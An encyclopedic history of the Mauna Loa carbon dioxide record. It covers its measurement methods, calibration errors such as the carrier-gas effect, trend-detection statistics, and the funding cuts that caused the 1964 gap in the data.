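# Funding crises of the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record

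## What the Mauna Loa record measures and how it began

The Mauna Loa record, or Keeling Curve, is the longest series of direct measurements of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The geochemist Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, part of the University of California at San Diego, started the measurements in March 1958 at an observatory on Mauna Loa, a volcano on the island of Hawaii. They supplied much of the first firm evidence that burning coal, oil and gas was adding carbon dioxide to the air. Keeling led the Scripps program until his death in 2005, and his son Ralph Keeling has led it since. The program has come close to losing its funding in most decades, although the sums were small, barely $200,000 a year according to the historian Spencer Weart in the American Institute of Physics's *Money for Keeling* (2024).

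The record measures carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules per million molecules of dry air. The average for 1959, the first full year, was 315.98 ppm. NOAA's *Trends in CO2* lists 429.12 ppm for July 2026, more than a third higher. NOAA's daily figure for November 19, 2026, was 429.2 ppm, up 2.6 ppm in a year, as reported in *CO₂ en el aire hoy, 21 de noviembre* (2026) on the Spanish news site ECOticias.

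The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US government's weather and ocean agency, owns and runs the observatory, and Scripps is in effect a guest there. Since May 1974 NOAA has also measured carbon dioxide alongside Scripps, using separate instruments.

### From infrared light to parts per million

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, which is why it warms the earth's surface and why it is easy to detect. *How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) describes the type of analyzer that both groups used for decades. A pump moves air slowly through a small cylinder with a window at each end. Infrared light enters through one window, and a detector behind the other converts the light that gets through into a voltage. When the cylinder contains more carbon dioxide, less light reaches the detector.

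The voltage depends on the total number of carbon dioxide molecules in the cylinder, which changes with pressure and temperature even when the composition of the air stays the same, so operators can't learn much about the atmosphere from the voltage alone. Water vapor also dilutes the other gases. Dry air with 372 ppm of carbon dioxide would measure 360.8 ppm if 3 percent of the mixture were vapor, so a cold trap freezes the water out first. To account for the other effects, the operators interrupt the flow of outside air and send a reference gas through the same cylinder, from a tank whose carbon dioxide content they already know. The air and the reference gas pass through within minutes of each other, under nearly the same conditions, so a drift in the lamp or the detector affects both, and the difference between the two signals is due to carbon dioxide.

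In each cycle, the early Scripps instrument measured air for 20 minutes and then a reference gas for 10 minutes, while a pen recorded the signal on a paper chart. Staff measured the height of the step in the trace where the instrument switched from one gas to the other. NOAA later ran three tanks of reference gas through its infrared analyzer every hour, for five minutes each. In one example, the tanks held 370.50, 379.93 and 389.72 ppm of carbon dioxide. The three known concentrations and their voltages define a curve, which a computer uses to convert the voltage for outside air into ppm.

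Any error in a reference gas passes into the record, so Scripps checked its tanks through a chain of comparisons, which Keeling, Bacastow and colleagues (1976) describe in *Atmospheric carbon dioxide variations at Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii*. The staff compared each working tank 20 or 30 times with longer-lived tanks at the observatory and another 30 times with similar ones in California. They checked the observatory's long-lived tanks against the Californian ones at least 50 times before use and 50 times after. The chain began with a few tanks whose contents Keeling's group had measured with a manometer, an instrument for measuring gas pressure. The operator freezes the carbon dioxide out of a sample with liquid nitrogen, lets it evaporate into a vessel of known volume, and calculates the amount of gas from its pressure and temperature. Keeling needed more than an hour for each sample,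 which was too slow for a continuous record but acceptable for a few standards.

This labor kept the uncertainty of the daily average below 0.1 ppm relative to the standards, when carbon dioxide was rising by about 1 ppm a year. Much of the later funding trouble concerned this kind of work, which is expensive and does not show in the finished graph.

In April 2019, NOAA switched to an analyzer that measures how quickly laser light fades between mirrors, according to *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008, since updated). The Scripps data archive, *Atmospheric Monthly In Situ CO2 Data*, still listed an infrared analyzer in November 2024. Both groups still calibrate their instruments against tanks of reference gas.

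### Clean air on an active volcano

Although Mauna Loa is a volcano that gives off carbon dioxide, the site was otherwise well suited to measuring the gas. The observatory stands 3,400 meters up the north slope on bare lava, about 30 kilometers from the nearest extensive vegetation, with thousands of miles of ocean beyond. Much of the air that reaches it has been mixing for days without large additions or losses of carbon dioxide, so it can represent a broad band of the northern Pacific. Scientists call this background air. The site was also practical because the Weather Bureau, the federal forecasting service, already had a hut near the summit and in 1955 was planning a building where people could live and look after complicated instruments.

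The volcanic gas comes from a line of vents about 4 kilometers upslope. After midnight, cool air drains down the mountain. On most nights this air is dry and its carbon dioxide content is steady, but on some nights it picks up gas from the vents. That gas has had no time to mix evenly, so the carbon dioxide readings fluctuate for up to several hours. Keeling's group recognized these periods by the fluctuations and left them out.

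During the day, the contamination is different because the sun warms the slope and air rises from the forests below, where plants have been removing carbon dioxide. Keeling and his coauthors found that the reading fell by about 1 ppm on average between noon and early evening, and by as much as 5 ppm in summer. Visitors also affected the readings. Large midday peaks became much more common after a paved road reached the station in July 1969, and they dropped off after March 1971, when a locked chain gate went up across the road half a kilometer from the air intakes.

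In the early years Keeling kept only data from periods of downslope or strong sideways wind when the concentration stayed nearly constant for several hours. NOAA applies similar tests by computer. It flags an hour if the readings scatter too widely (a standard deviation above 0.30 ppm), if the average jumps by more than 0.25 ppm from the hour before, or if the hour falls between 11 a.m. and 7 p.m., when air from the forests is likely. In 2014 only 37.9 percent of hours passed every test. The afternoon rule alone flagged 30.6 percent of the year's hours and the scatter rule 6.6 percent, so NOAA flagged far more hours because of plants than because of variable volcanic gas at night. NOAA keeps the flagged hours in its files, where anyone can apply different rules.

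Although most hours of data are discarded, two comparisons suggest that this selection did not produce the rise in carbon dioxide. Scripps and NOAA select background air by different methods, yet their monthly averages differed by a mean of only 0.07 ppm over 1974–2019. The carbon dioxide concentration at the South Pole, where there is no forest or volcanic vent to screen out, has risen at a similar rate.

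### A snapshot or a continuous record

Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in 1955 as a young researcher at the California Institute of Technology. His funding had little to do with climate. The Southern California Air Pollution Foundation, which car and oil companies had created to study smog, paid for a survey, and the Atomic Energy Commission contributed through a contract for work on isotopes. Published values ranged from under 200 ppm to over 350 ppm depending on the place, and a new Scandinavian network was reporting similar scatter. Using a more exact method, Keeling kept getting about 315 ppm around midday in forests, on beaches and on mountains. For five days in March 1956, the reading at 3,500 meters in California's White Mountains hardly changed.

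Those results reached Harry Wexler, head of research at the Weather Bureau, as governments were preparing the International Geophysical Year (IGY). This program of worldwide observation ran from July 1957 to December 1958 and brought large but temporary funding. Two decades later, Keeling recalled in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2* that he was summoned to Washington early in 1956 for an interview that lasted almost exactly 15 minutes. He proposed a continuously recording analyzer on Mauna Loa and perhaps a second in Antarctica. Wexler asked a good deal about costs and decided to press for the plan.

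Keeling took a gamble when he bought four analyzers from the Applied Physics Corporation with IGY funds from the Weather Bureau. The analyzer was industrial equipment, and even its manufacturer did not promise that it was accurate enough. Keeling had never tested one, and the firm had none to lend. Suitable reference gases did not exist. Most of the IGY planners who heard of the scheme thought the expense unnecessary, since carbon dioxide seemed to vary so much that ordinary chemical methods would do.

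Roger Revelle, the director of Scripps, had by then hired Keeling and found the money for a laboratory. Revelle took the question seriously, and in 1957 he and the chemist Hans Suess described the burning of fossil fuels as a vast geophysical experiment that humanity was carrying out unintentionally. But he wanted a worldwide snapshot of carbon dioxide in air and sea, taken from ships, aircraft and scattered stations, that someone could repeat about 20 years later. This made sense given what people believed in 1956. If local variation was large and the yearly rise small, continuous measurements at one spot would mostly record noise, and it was better to wait until the rise was big enough to stand out. The ships and aircraft would also be available only during the IGY.

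Neither side knew how regular the variation would turn out to be. According to the Scripps tables in Keeling and Whorf (2001), *Atmospheric CO2 concentrations (ppmv) derived from in situ air samples*, the monthly average at Mauna Loa fell from 318.29 ppm in May 1959 to 313.34 ppm in October, a drop of about 5 ppm. The annual average rose by only 0.93 ppm between 1959 and 1960. Two snapshots from different months could thus have misjudged the rise by about five years' worth. Comparing the same month in each year would have helped, but nobody yet had a reliable picture of the cycle, and the European data put the peak in January, whereas at Mauna Loa it comes in May. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* adds that with one campaign every decade or two, a skeptic could reasonably ask whether the later points were comparable with the earlier ones, or whether the rise was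 a chance fluctuation.

Nearly everything on record about this disagreement comes from Keeling or Scripps, and Weart's history also relies on Keeling's recollections, so Revelle's case may have been better than it now sounds. The disagreement delayed the work. When the Mauna Loa equipment was ready, Revelle wanted the aircraft and ship sampling to come first and, by Keeling's account, would not sign the travel orders for Hawaii. Wexler grew anxious as the IGY ran on and sent Keeling a meteorologist, Ben Harlin, who had operated an analyzer in Antarctica. Harlin and Jack Pales, the observatory's first director, installed the instrument in March 1958 without Keeling.

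### The first results

On its first day the analyzer read about 313 ppm, within 1 ppm of what Keeling had told Harlin to expect, though the agreement was luck. (Scripps now lists 315.71 ppm for that month, after corrections to its calibration.) The concentration rose by 1 ppm in April and rose again in May. The power then failed for several weeks, and when measurements resumed in July, the concentration was below its March level. Keeling began to fear that the readings would be hopelessly erratic. They started to climb month by month only after his first visit, in November, and in 1959 the whole pattern repeated almost exactly.

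Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa rose and fell in a seasonal cycle. Plants across the northern hemisphere take up the gas during the growing season, and decay and respiration return it over the winter. Keeling supported this explanation with samples from 1955 and 1956, in which the carbon added and removed had the isotopic make-up of land plants.

In *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere*, Keeling (1960) reported a long-term rise in carbon dioxide. The best evidence came from the South Pole rather than Hawaii. The South Pole had the longest series, which showed an increase of about 1.3 ppm a year, while for the northern Pacific Keeling gave only a range of 0.5 to 1.2 ppm a year. The South Pole figures came from air collected in glass flasks, much as Revelle had wanted, but sampled repeatedly at one place over more than two years. The continuous analyzer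 was therefore not strictly necessary to detect a rise. Frequent, comparable samples from a clean site were enough, at least in the far south, where Keeling found no seasonal cycle to obscure the trend.

Two years of data could still be misleading about what the rise meant. Fossil fuels were releasing enough carbon dioxide to raise the concentration by 1.4 ppm a year if all of it stayed in the air, and the observed rise of 1.3 ppm was so close to that figure that the oceans might have seemed to absorb almost nothing. Keeling warned against that conclusion in the same paper. By early 1962, more than three years after the IGY ended, four years of measurements from Mauna Loa showed clearly that only about half of the gas was staying in the air.

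### The bodies that paid or refused to pay

The money nearly ended with the IGY. By November 1958 so little remained that the carbon dioxide measurements faced a stop. Suess asked Revelle to move about $10,000 of IGY money from Suess's own carbon-14 research to Keeling's program, and turned to the Atomic Energy Commission to support his own laboratory instead. Such a rescue was possible because agencies in those years left scientists a good deal of freedom in how they spent a grant. Keeling had meanwhile applied for a federal research grant. From then on the program depended mainly on four bodies:

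- The Weather Bureau, whose main business was forecasting, provided the observatory and its staff. It later became part of NOAA, a unit of which took over the running of the observatory in 1973.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF) makes federal grants for basic research, and looks above all for new findings.
- The Department of Energy (DOE), which dates from 1977, came to the subject because carbon dioxide is a by-product of most of the energy it deals with.
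- The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), an intergovernmental body for weather, mattered more for its endorsement than for its money. It also designates the laboratory that maintains the world's reference gases for carbon dioxide, which was Scripps until 1995 and has been NOAA since.

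## What a gap or a change of method does to a long record

By the early 1960s carbon dioxide was clearly rising, so funders could reasonably ask what another year of measurements would add. The answer depends on how quickly a record becomes more informative as it lengthens, and on how much of that gain a gap or a change of instrument can undo. Both can be estimated roughly using statistics.

### The years needed to detect a trend

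Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, treated a monthly record as the sum of a straight-line trend, a seasonal cycle and noise. In environmental records the noise is usually correlated from one month to the next, so an unusually high month tends to be followed by another high one. A run of high months can look like the start of a trend, so analysts need a longer record to tell the two apart.

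Their formula for the years of monthly data needed to detect a trend is

n = [(3.3 s / w) × √((1 + p) / (1 − p))]^(2/3)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise, w is the trend per year, and p is the correlation between one month's noise and the next. The 3.3 comes from their standard of proof. They count a trend as detected when the estimate lies more than two standard errors from zero, and they want a 90 percent chance of getting such an estimate. For that, the true trend has to be about 3.3 standard errors.

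The power of 2/3 arises because the standard error is inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power 3/2. Doubling the length doubles both the number of readings and the time they span, which cuts the error by a factor of about 2.8. Doubling the number of readings within the same period would cut it by a factor of 1.4 at best.

If the noise is 0.5 ppm and the correlation is 0.8, for example, the square root equals 3. For a rise of 0.7 ppm a year, roughly what Mauna Loa showed in its first years, the quantity in square brackets is about 7, and detecting the trend takes about 4 years. For a trend of 0.05 ppm a year, the quantity is 99 and detection takes about 21 years. The same formula also gives the smallest trend that a record of a given length is likely to reveal, which is about 0.16 ppm a year after 10 years, 0.055 after 20 and 0.02 after 40.

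These inputs are round numbers, and the real noise may have been lower. Keeling and colleagues found that the monthly averages up to 1971 scattered around a smooth curve by only 0.27 ppm, which would reduce the 21 years to about 14. But their curve could bend, so it followed some of the slow variation that the formula counts as noise. The formula is also approximate and gives too many years when the correlation is strong. The exact expression, from the same paper as the formula, gives 3 years for the larger trend and still about 21 for the smaller one.

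A trend in carbon dioxide is easy to detect by the standards of the field. Weatherhead and colleagues applied their method to ultraviolet radiation on the same mountain and calculated that detecting the change they expected from ozone loss would take 97 years, because that change was small and the radiation varies widely from month to month.

### Signals that took decades

The best-known result from Mauna Loa therefore did not depend on a long unbroken record. Two years of data gave a rough estimate of the rise, and four were enough to establish how much of the carbon from fossil fuels was staying in the air. Both findings would have stood even if the measurements had stopped for good in 1963. Much of the benefit of later funding was the ability to detect smaller and slower changes.

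In about 1973, after some 15 years of measurements, Scripps researchers found a link between the carbon dioxide record and El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs weather around the world. The measurements had covered only a handful of El Niño events by then. Using data up to 1971, Keeling and colleagues tested for cycles of two to six years and detected none. A search for regular cycles is poorly suited to El Niño, which has no fixed period. The link appears when one compares the record's departures from its trend with the Southern Oscillation, the seesaw of air pressure across the Pacific that accompanies El Niño.

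Variations lasting about a decade took longer to identify, because in a short record they look the same as a change in the underlying trend. Keeling's group described them in 1995, using 37 years of data. Scripps Institution of Oceanography credits the group's 1995 work with showing that the northern hemisphere outside the tropics was absorbing more carbon dioxide than expected.

Changes in the seasonal cycle took the longest to appear. In 1978, after nearly 20 years of measurements, Keeling reported that the cycle still showed no significant change. *Increased activity of northern vegetation inferred from atmospheric CO2 measurements* (Keeling, 1996) did report one. Since the early 1960s the swing between the yearly high and low had grown by 20 percent at Mauna Loa and by 40 percent at Point Barrow in Alaska, according to Down To Earth's *Springing a surprise*. The concentration had also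 begun its yearly fall earlier, a sign that plants were starting to grow sooner.

At Mauna Loa, 20 percent of the roughly 6 ppm cycle is a little over 1 ppm. Over three decades, that is about 0.04 ppm a year, close to the smaller trend in the example above. The comparison is loose because the formula applies to the average level, not the size of a cycle, but it helps explain why 20 years had not been enough.

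The seasonal cycle is a partial counterexample to the claim, which Scripps has an interest in making, that only a long record could have produced these findings. *Enhanced seasonal exchange of CO2 by northern ecosystems since 1960* (2013) compared recent flights over the North Pacific and Arctic Oceans with flights made between 1958 and 1961. Between 3 and 6 kilometers up, the seasonal cycle had grown by 50 percent north of latitude 45° and by less than 25 percent between 10° and 45°. Two campaigns half a century apart, much like the snapshots Revelle had wanted, were enough to reveal a large change, but not to show when it happened or whether it was steady. The early flights were useful only because their results could still be compared with modern ones.

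### Level shifts and overlap

A level shift is a false step in a record, caused by a change of instrument, site, method or calibration. If nobody knows its size, the analyst has to estimate the step and the trend from the same data, and can mistake part of one for the other.

A step does the most damage when it falls halfway through the record, because it effectively leaves two series of half the length. Each gives the trend with about 2.8 times the error of the full record, and averaging the two reduces this to about 2 times. In the short formula, the number of years needed grows by a factor of 1.59, so the 21 years for a trend of 0.05 ppm become 34. The exact expression gives 29, because with a correlation of 0.8 the noise just before the break resembles the noise just after it, which makes the step easier to measure. One undocumented change halfway through therefore adds between 8 and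 13 years. A step a quarter of the way through lengthens the time needed by about a third.

Overlooking the step is worse, because the analyst gets a wrong answer that looks precise. An unnoticed jump of 1 ppm halfway through a 20-year record adds a false trend of about 0.075 ppm a year, more than the 0.05 ppm in the example. Weatherhead and colleagues describe a real case in ultraviolet measurements at Albuquerque between 1978 and 1990. A straight-line fit showed a decline of 0.85 percent a year, four times its standard error. When they allowed for a step in September 1986, they estimated the step as a drop of about 9 percent, and the trend became a rise of 0.1 percent a year with an error three times as large as the trend itself. They did not know what had caused the step.

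A gap alone does much less harm than a change of method, because a few missing months in the middle of a record hardly alter the slope of a line drawn through the rest. But if the instrument or the reference gases change while measurements are stopped, nobody can show that the readings before and after the gap are on the same scale.

Operators usually protect a record by running the old and new instruments side by side before retiring the old one. Both measure the same air, so the effects of weather and season largely cancel out of the difference between them. A short overlap can therefore determine the size of a step better than years of data on either side of it. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated the benefit for a 10-year record with a break in the middle and a correlation of 0.5. Without any comparison of the instruments, the error in the trend was 1.8 times what it would have been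 with no break. With a comparison that determined the step to within a third of the random monthly noise, it was 1.2 times the no-break error.

NOAA has taken parallel measurements at Mauna Loa since 1974, so the station has two overlapping records. NOAA also checks its analyzer against air that staff collect every week in pairs of glass flasks. They fill one set from the analyzer's intake line and the other on the lava with a battery-powered pump. On average the first set differs from the analyzer by 0.08 ppm and the second by 0.12 ppm, according to Tans and Thoning. The pumped samples share no tubing with the analyzer, so they can reveal a leak or a fault in the drying equipment that reference gases would miss.

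### The carrier-gas effect

The carbon dioxide values that Scripps first published for Mauna Loa were too low, by about 3 ppm for 1959 and almost 4 ppm for 1971. The main cause was the carrier gas, the gas mixed with the carbon dioxide in the reference tanks. Smaller errors in the opposite direction partly offset its effect.

The tanks contained carbon dioxide in pure nitrogen. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light only in certain narrow bands of wavelength. Collisions with neighboring molecules widen these bands, which lets the gas absorb more light. Nitrogen widens them more than oxygen or argon does, and dry air is about 21 percent oxygen and 1 percent argon, so the same amount of carbon dioxide absorbs slightly less light in air than in nitrogen. An operator who compares outside air with one of these tanks will measure too little carbon dioxide in the air, even if the tank's label is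 exactly right.

In practice the error also depends on the detector's design, and in some makes of analyzer it goes the other way. Suppose the air contains 320 ppm and the nitrogen tank 318 ppm. The Scripps analyzer, which read such air about 3.9 ppm low at sea level, would measure about 316 ppm, below the tank. An analyzer with an error of 2 ppm in the opposite direction would measure 322 ppm, above the tank. Each instrument could give the same reading every day, so repeating the measurement would not reveal the error. But when one analyzer put the air above the reference gas and another put it below, something other than carbon dioxide had to be affecting the signal.

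Takahashi, Weaver and Prince (1976), in *The effect of oxygen in the carrier gas for infrared gas analysis*, tested two widely used makes of infrared gas analyzer, the Applied Physics and the Unor, and found that they responded differently. In the Applied Physics analyzer, the make Scripps used at Mauna Loa, switching between pure nitrogen and a mixture with 21 percent oxygen changed the result by about 1.7 percent, or more than 5 ppm at 320 ppm. This is well above the figure Scripps obtained, so a correction taken from another laboratory's instrument could have left an error of over 1 ppm.

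Keeling and colleagues measured the effect on their own equipment in two ways. They used the manometer to find the true carbon dioxide content of tanks of compressed air and of nitrogen mixtures, then ran the same tanks through the infrared analyzer. They also mixed carbon dioxide with various carrier gases in known proportions. At 320 ppm the two methods gave corrections of 3.89 and 3.88 ppm. Oxygen accounted for 3.68 ppm of the first figure and argon for 0.21 ppm.

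The effect also grew as the pressure inside the analyzer fell, and air pressure at the observatory is about three-quarters of that at sea level. Tests in California gave an extra correction of 0.44 ppm, while less precise tests on the mountain gave 0.37 ppm. In total, the carrier gas had lowered the Mauna Loa readings by about 4.3 ppm, which was more than carbon dioxide rose in five years at that time.

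The error hardly affected the estimated trend because it was the same throughout the record. If Scripps had switched to tanks of carbon dioxide in air without correcting for the difference, the record would have shifted abruptly to a new level. Such a switch halfway through a 20-year record would have added a false rise of about 0.3 ppm a year to the estimated trend.

Comparisons between stations were more vulnerable to measurement error. In the mid-1970s all but one station used nitrogen mixtures as reference gases, and the stations did not all have the same make of analyzer, so the equipment alone could produce a difference of several ppm between two places. In 1979 NOAA began work on reference gases made from dried natural air, which cancel the carrier gas error because the tank and the sample contain the same carrier gas.

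### Errors that later work could and could not repair

Scripps was able to correct its values back to 1958 because it still had the analyzers and the long-lived reference tanks, which let its staff determine the error in 1974 and apply the correction to old readings. They also deposited the individual tank calibrations and the daily averages for 1964–1970 with a documentation service, where other researchers could check or redo the calculations. Much of this would have been impossible if Scripps had scrapped the old equipment or kept only the finished monthly averages.

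NOAA plans for the same kind of repair. It stores the raw output of its analyzers and recalibrates each reference tank after use. It recalls a tank when about a fifth of the gas is left, because the carbon dioxide content tends to drift more at low pressure. If the content has drifted, staff can recalculate every value that depended on that tank.

The old Scripps tanks also had a slow drift. Manometer measurements in 1959, 1961, 1970, 1972 and 1974 showed that the group's system of reference gases was drifting by about 0.06 ppm a year. Extending the air measurements would never have exposed this, because a steady drift in the standards looks the same as a steady trend in the atmosphere. Only the slow work with the manometer could tell the two apart. The formula for level shifts does not cover this kind of error, and the drift was larger than the trend of 0.05 ppm that takes 21 years to detect.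 Correcting for the drift, the carrier gas and the scale of the analyzer increased the measured rise between 1959 and 1971 from 9.70 to 10.69 ppm.

Measurements missed during a gap can't be made later. A funding crisis interrupted the record in 1964 and left February to May without usable monthly averages. Keeling and colleagues filled those months with values from a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the data. This does no harm to the long-term trend, but the filled values can't show whether anything unusual happened in those months.

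The gap also cast doubt on the measurements from the years around it. Carbon dioxide seemed to rise more slowly in the early and middle 1960s. In 1976, Keeling and colleagues were reluctant to rule out that part of this slowdown was an artifact of the instruments, because of the gap. There was no other continuous record from the northern hemisphere that could settle the question.

Bacastow (1979), in *Dip in the atmospheric CO2 level during the mid-1960's*, later removed the effect of the Southern Oscillation from the Mauna Loa and South Pole records and found a similar dip in both. The dip followed the 1963 eruption of Agung, a volcano in Indonesia, and Bacastow suggested that cooler sea surfaces had caused it. The agreement between the two records makes a real slowdown more likely, since a fault in the Hawaiian analyzer would not have affected measurements in Antarctica. It is weaker evidence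 against a fault in the reference gases, because Scripps calibrated both records. A separate group with its own standards could have checked for such a fault at the time, but NOAA's measurements on Mauna Loa began only ten years after the gap.

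## The shutdown of 1964: temporary money in an agency with another mission

The 1964 gap stems from how the measurements were first supported. The Geophysical Year provided temporary funding, and the Weather Bureau, whose mission was forecasting, provided the building and its staff. The funding had nearly run out eight months after the first reading on Mauna Loa. The Bureau's support lasted about five years longer.

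### Suess's ten thousand dollars

Keeling and the Scripps chemist Norris Rakestraw had prepared for the end of the IGY by applying to NSF for a grant in June 1958, three months after the analyzer started on Mauna Loa. NSF's budget was growing, partly because the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed Americans, and Keeling eventually got his money. It had evidently not arrived by November, when Suess stepped in.

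When Suess offered Keeling the $10,000 from his carbon-14 money, he wrote to Revelle on November 14 that the program "should be continued under all circumstances", according to Weart's AIP history. Suess could afford the offer because the Atomic Energy Commission was always willing to pay for research on radioactive isotopes.

The Mauna Loa data showed little at that point, since the steady rise that reassured Keeling was only beginning. The first full year of Antarctic data was starting to suggest a rise, but Suess was acting mostly on his belief that the question was worth pursuing and on his confidence in Keeling.

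The $10,000 transfer was small even then. According to Weart, the program needed roughly $100,000 a year a few years later, and at that rate $10,000 would last about five weeks. Costs in 1958 may have been lower, but the transfer can hardly have done more than support the program until the NSF grant. Weart thinks the exact source of the money mattered less than the field being well funded, which allowed a few senior scientists to keep a small project going.

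Suess and Revelle could move research money between laboratories, but they could not pay the staff of a federal observatory. Even once NSF was supporting Keeling's group in California, the record still depended on the Weather Bureau for the station, transport and people on the mountain. Someone there had to compare the reference gases every few days, check the air lines for contamination and keep a diesel generator running, since the observatory had no outside electricity until July 1967. If either agency withdrew, the other's money would not be enough to continue the record.

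### The cuts of 1963

Harry Wexler, who had found the money for the analyzers and pushed to get one installed on Mauna Loa, died in 1962. Congress then cut the federal budget, and the Weather Bureau had to stop paying for research with no direct bearing on forecasts. According to Weart, the carbon dioxide measurements lost their funding under this general rule, just as the results were beginning to look solid, and nobody had singled them out.

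Keeling described the consequences in his memoir, *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth* (1998). The observatory's staff shrank from eight to three. Sampling from ships and aircraft ended, and the continuous analyzer at the South Pole shut down at the end of 1963. Keeling wrote in 1978 that cost "contributed to the decision" to close the analyzer. At one point, the staff on Mauna Loa heard that the whole station would probably close.

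Wexler might not have been able to prevent this, because the cut came from Congress and a head of research could not have overruled it. But an agency under such an order still must choose which projects to drop first and which to describe as useful for forecasting, and the carbon dioxide work had lost the senior official most likely to argue for it.

### The missing months

The monthly file that Keeling and Whorf published in 2001 has values for January and May 1964 but none for February, March or April. In 1976, Keeling and colleagues had treated May as missing too and estimated its value from a fitted curve. The likely reason is that measurements resumed partway through May, leaving too few good days for the 1976 paper, and that a later revision of the data used those days anyway.

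The damage extended beyond those months. The 1976 paper's counts of days with steady, usable readings add up to 155 for 1964, compared with 323 for 1965. January had 18 such days. After the restart, June had 9, and August and September had 14 each. The count did not approach its normal level until November.

Whether the gap appears on a graph depends on which column of the data someone plots. Scripps marks missing months with -99.99, but the file also has a column that fills them with values from a smooth curve, according to the header reproduced in *Keeling Curve Data* (Kelleher, 2024). A line plotted from that column has no break in the spring of 1964.

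The Scripps Institution of Oceanography has described the period inconsistently. On its page of lessons from the record, it introduces Keeling's program as one that "continued without interruption from the late 1950's through the present", but later says the program "was actually shut down for a period in 1964" after Congress ordered budget cuts. Only the second statement fits the data.

"Without interruption" is fair only in the sense that the program survived. Air can be collected in glass flasks without an analyzer on the mountain, and the station index, Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii*, lists flask measurements from 1960 onward. But Keeling and his coauthors used a fitted curve to fill the gap in 1976. If there had been good flask samples from those months, they would presumably have used them to fill the gap, or at least to check it.

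### A fault that nobody was there to repair

The accounts of how the analyzer stopped do not quite agree. In 1978 Keeling blamed disruptions while the observatory was threatened with closure. In his 1998 memoir he wrote that the reduced staff shut the equipment down at the first fault. Weart writes that the delicate instrument broke down in the spring of 1964 "despite long hours of work by staff on the mountain". He thanks Forrest Mims, who has written a history of the observatory, for this information and cites a personal communication rather than a document from the time.

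In Keeling's account the staff gave up quickly, while in Weart's they did all they could. Keeling, who was based in California, had reason to stress the cuts, and someone telling the history from the observatory's side has reason to defend the people there. Weart also dates the analyzer's failure to spring, which doesn't explain why February has no usable average. There may have been several weeks of trouble before the final stop.

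Both versions include a technical fault. It seems to have been repairable, since according to NOAA the analyzer installed in March 1958, which used radio tubes, kept collecting data in its original configuration until January 2006. Instruments at remote stations often break down, and this one had already lost weeks to power failures in 1958. But in 1964, three people were doing the work of eight and did not know whether the station would stay open. The cuts therefore probably explain why the gap lasted three months or more, even if they did not cause the fault.

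### How the measurements restarted

Keeling pleaded for money in Washington, but by his own account his pleas had no effect until the measurements stopped. NSF then agreed to pay for a technician, and work resumed in May 1964. Weart adds that Keeling used the breakdown as an argument for a full-time position.

The request for a technician was well chosen because NSF could not restore the Weather Bureau's budget but could pay one person to look after one instrument. This made the record less dependent on how the Bureau divided its remaining staff. The arrangement would still have failed if the Bureau had carried out its threat to close the observatory.

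The technician's start date is also unclear. Keeling's memoir dates the hiring to May 1964, while NOAA credits John Chin of the observatory's staff with tending the analyzer from 1963 to 2004. Chin may have worked there before taking charge of the carbon dioxide equipment, or NOAA's date may be a year off. By 1976 he was a coauthor of the main paper on the record, with NOAA as his affiliation.

Accounts from Scripps tend to credit the rescue to Keeling's persistence. According to the lessons page, the program would have ended in 1964 if he had not pushed hard. *The Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009), co-written by his son Ralph, names his tenacity in keeping the program funded as one of three themes of his career. Persistence was probably necessary, since nobody else is known to have fought as hard for the measurements. But Keeling was just as persistent before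 the analyzer stopped, and on his own evidence that achieved nothing. The difference afterward was that officials faced an actual gap in the record instead of a warning about one.

That interpretation rests almost entirely on what Keeling remembered more than 30 years later. NSF might already have been considering the request, in which case the timing was partly a coincidence. NSF's file on the grant would be better evidence than the memoir or the histories that draw on it.

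### If the measurements had ended for good

The main findings had been established by 1964, but the early record did not show that the rise was about to speed up. In the corrected annual averages of Keeling and colleagues, carbon dioxide rose by 0.72 ppm a year from 1959 to 1963 and by 0.67 ppm a year from 1963 to 1967. The rate then nearly doubled, to 1.28 ppm a year from 1967 to 1971.

Suppose the Scripps program had closed in January 1964 and NOAA had still started its own measurements on the mountain in May 1974. A straight line through the 1959 and 1963 averages in Keeling and Whorf's file gives about 327.3 ppm for 1974, but the actual figure was 330.25 ppm. Researchers would have found about 3 ppm more than they expected and wondered whether the rise had accelerated or the two groups' instruments disagreed.

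They might not have been able to tell, because the carrier-gas effect had lowered Scripps's published values by a similar amount. If the laboratory had closed in 1964, the equipment that later revealed the size of the error could easily have been lost, and the published average for 1963 would have stayed at 315.83 ppm. Comparing that figure with a correctly calibrated 330.25 ppm for 1974 would have given a rise of 14.4 ppm over eleven years, when the true rise was 11.3 ppm.

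Other measurements would have filled part of the gap. Between 1959 and 1971 carbon dioxide rose by 3.1 percent at the South Pole and by 3.4 percent at Mauna Loa, so continued flask sampling in Antarctica could have shown the overall increase nearly as well. But that sampling was part of the same Scripps program. In the north, a University of Washington project measured carbon dioxide near Point Barrow from 1961 to 1967, and the Swedish researchers Bert Bolin and Walter Bischof collected air from aircraft. They warned that their flights were too irregular to reveal changes in the yearly increase.

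In 1978, Keeling considered what would have happened if the stations had never opened. He thought the Swedish group would have produced much better data within a year or two, because Bischof had taken over its measurements in 1959 and was already using an infrared analyzer. But he thought the Scandinavians lacked the money for a station as good as Mauna Loa, and that by 1964 American budgets were so tight that nobody would have started such work for at least several more years. If he was right, the temporary IGY funds were valuable because they arrived during the short period when someone was willing to pay for an expensive, untested idea. Tight budgets would also have made it hard to reopen a station that closed in 1964, although its first six years of results would have given its supporters a far stronger case.

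### The endorsement of 1965

In 1965 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee called for monitoring carbon dioxide "for at least the next several decades". The panel's support for the program was not entirely independent, because Revelle chaired the group that wrote the section on carbon dioxide and Keeling was one of its members.

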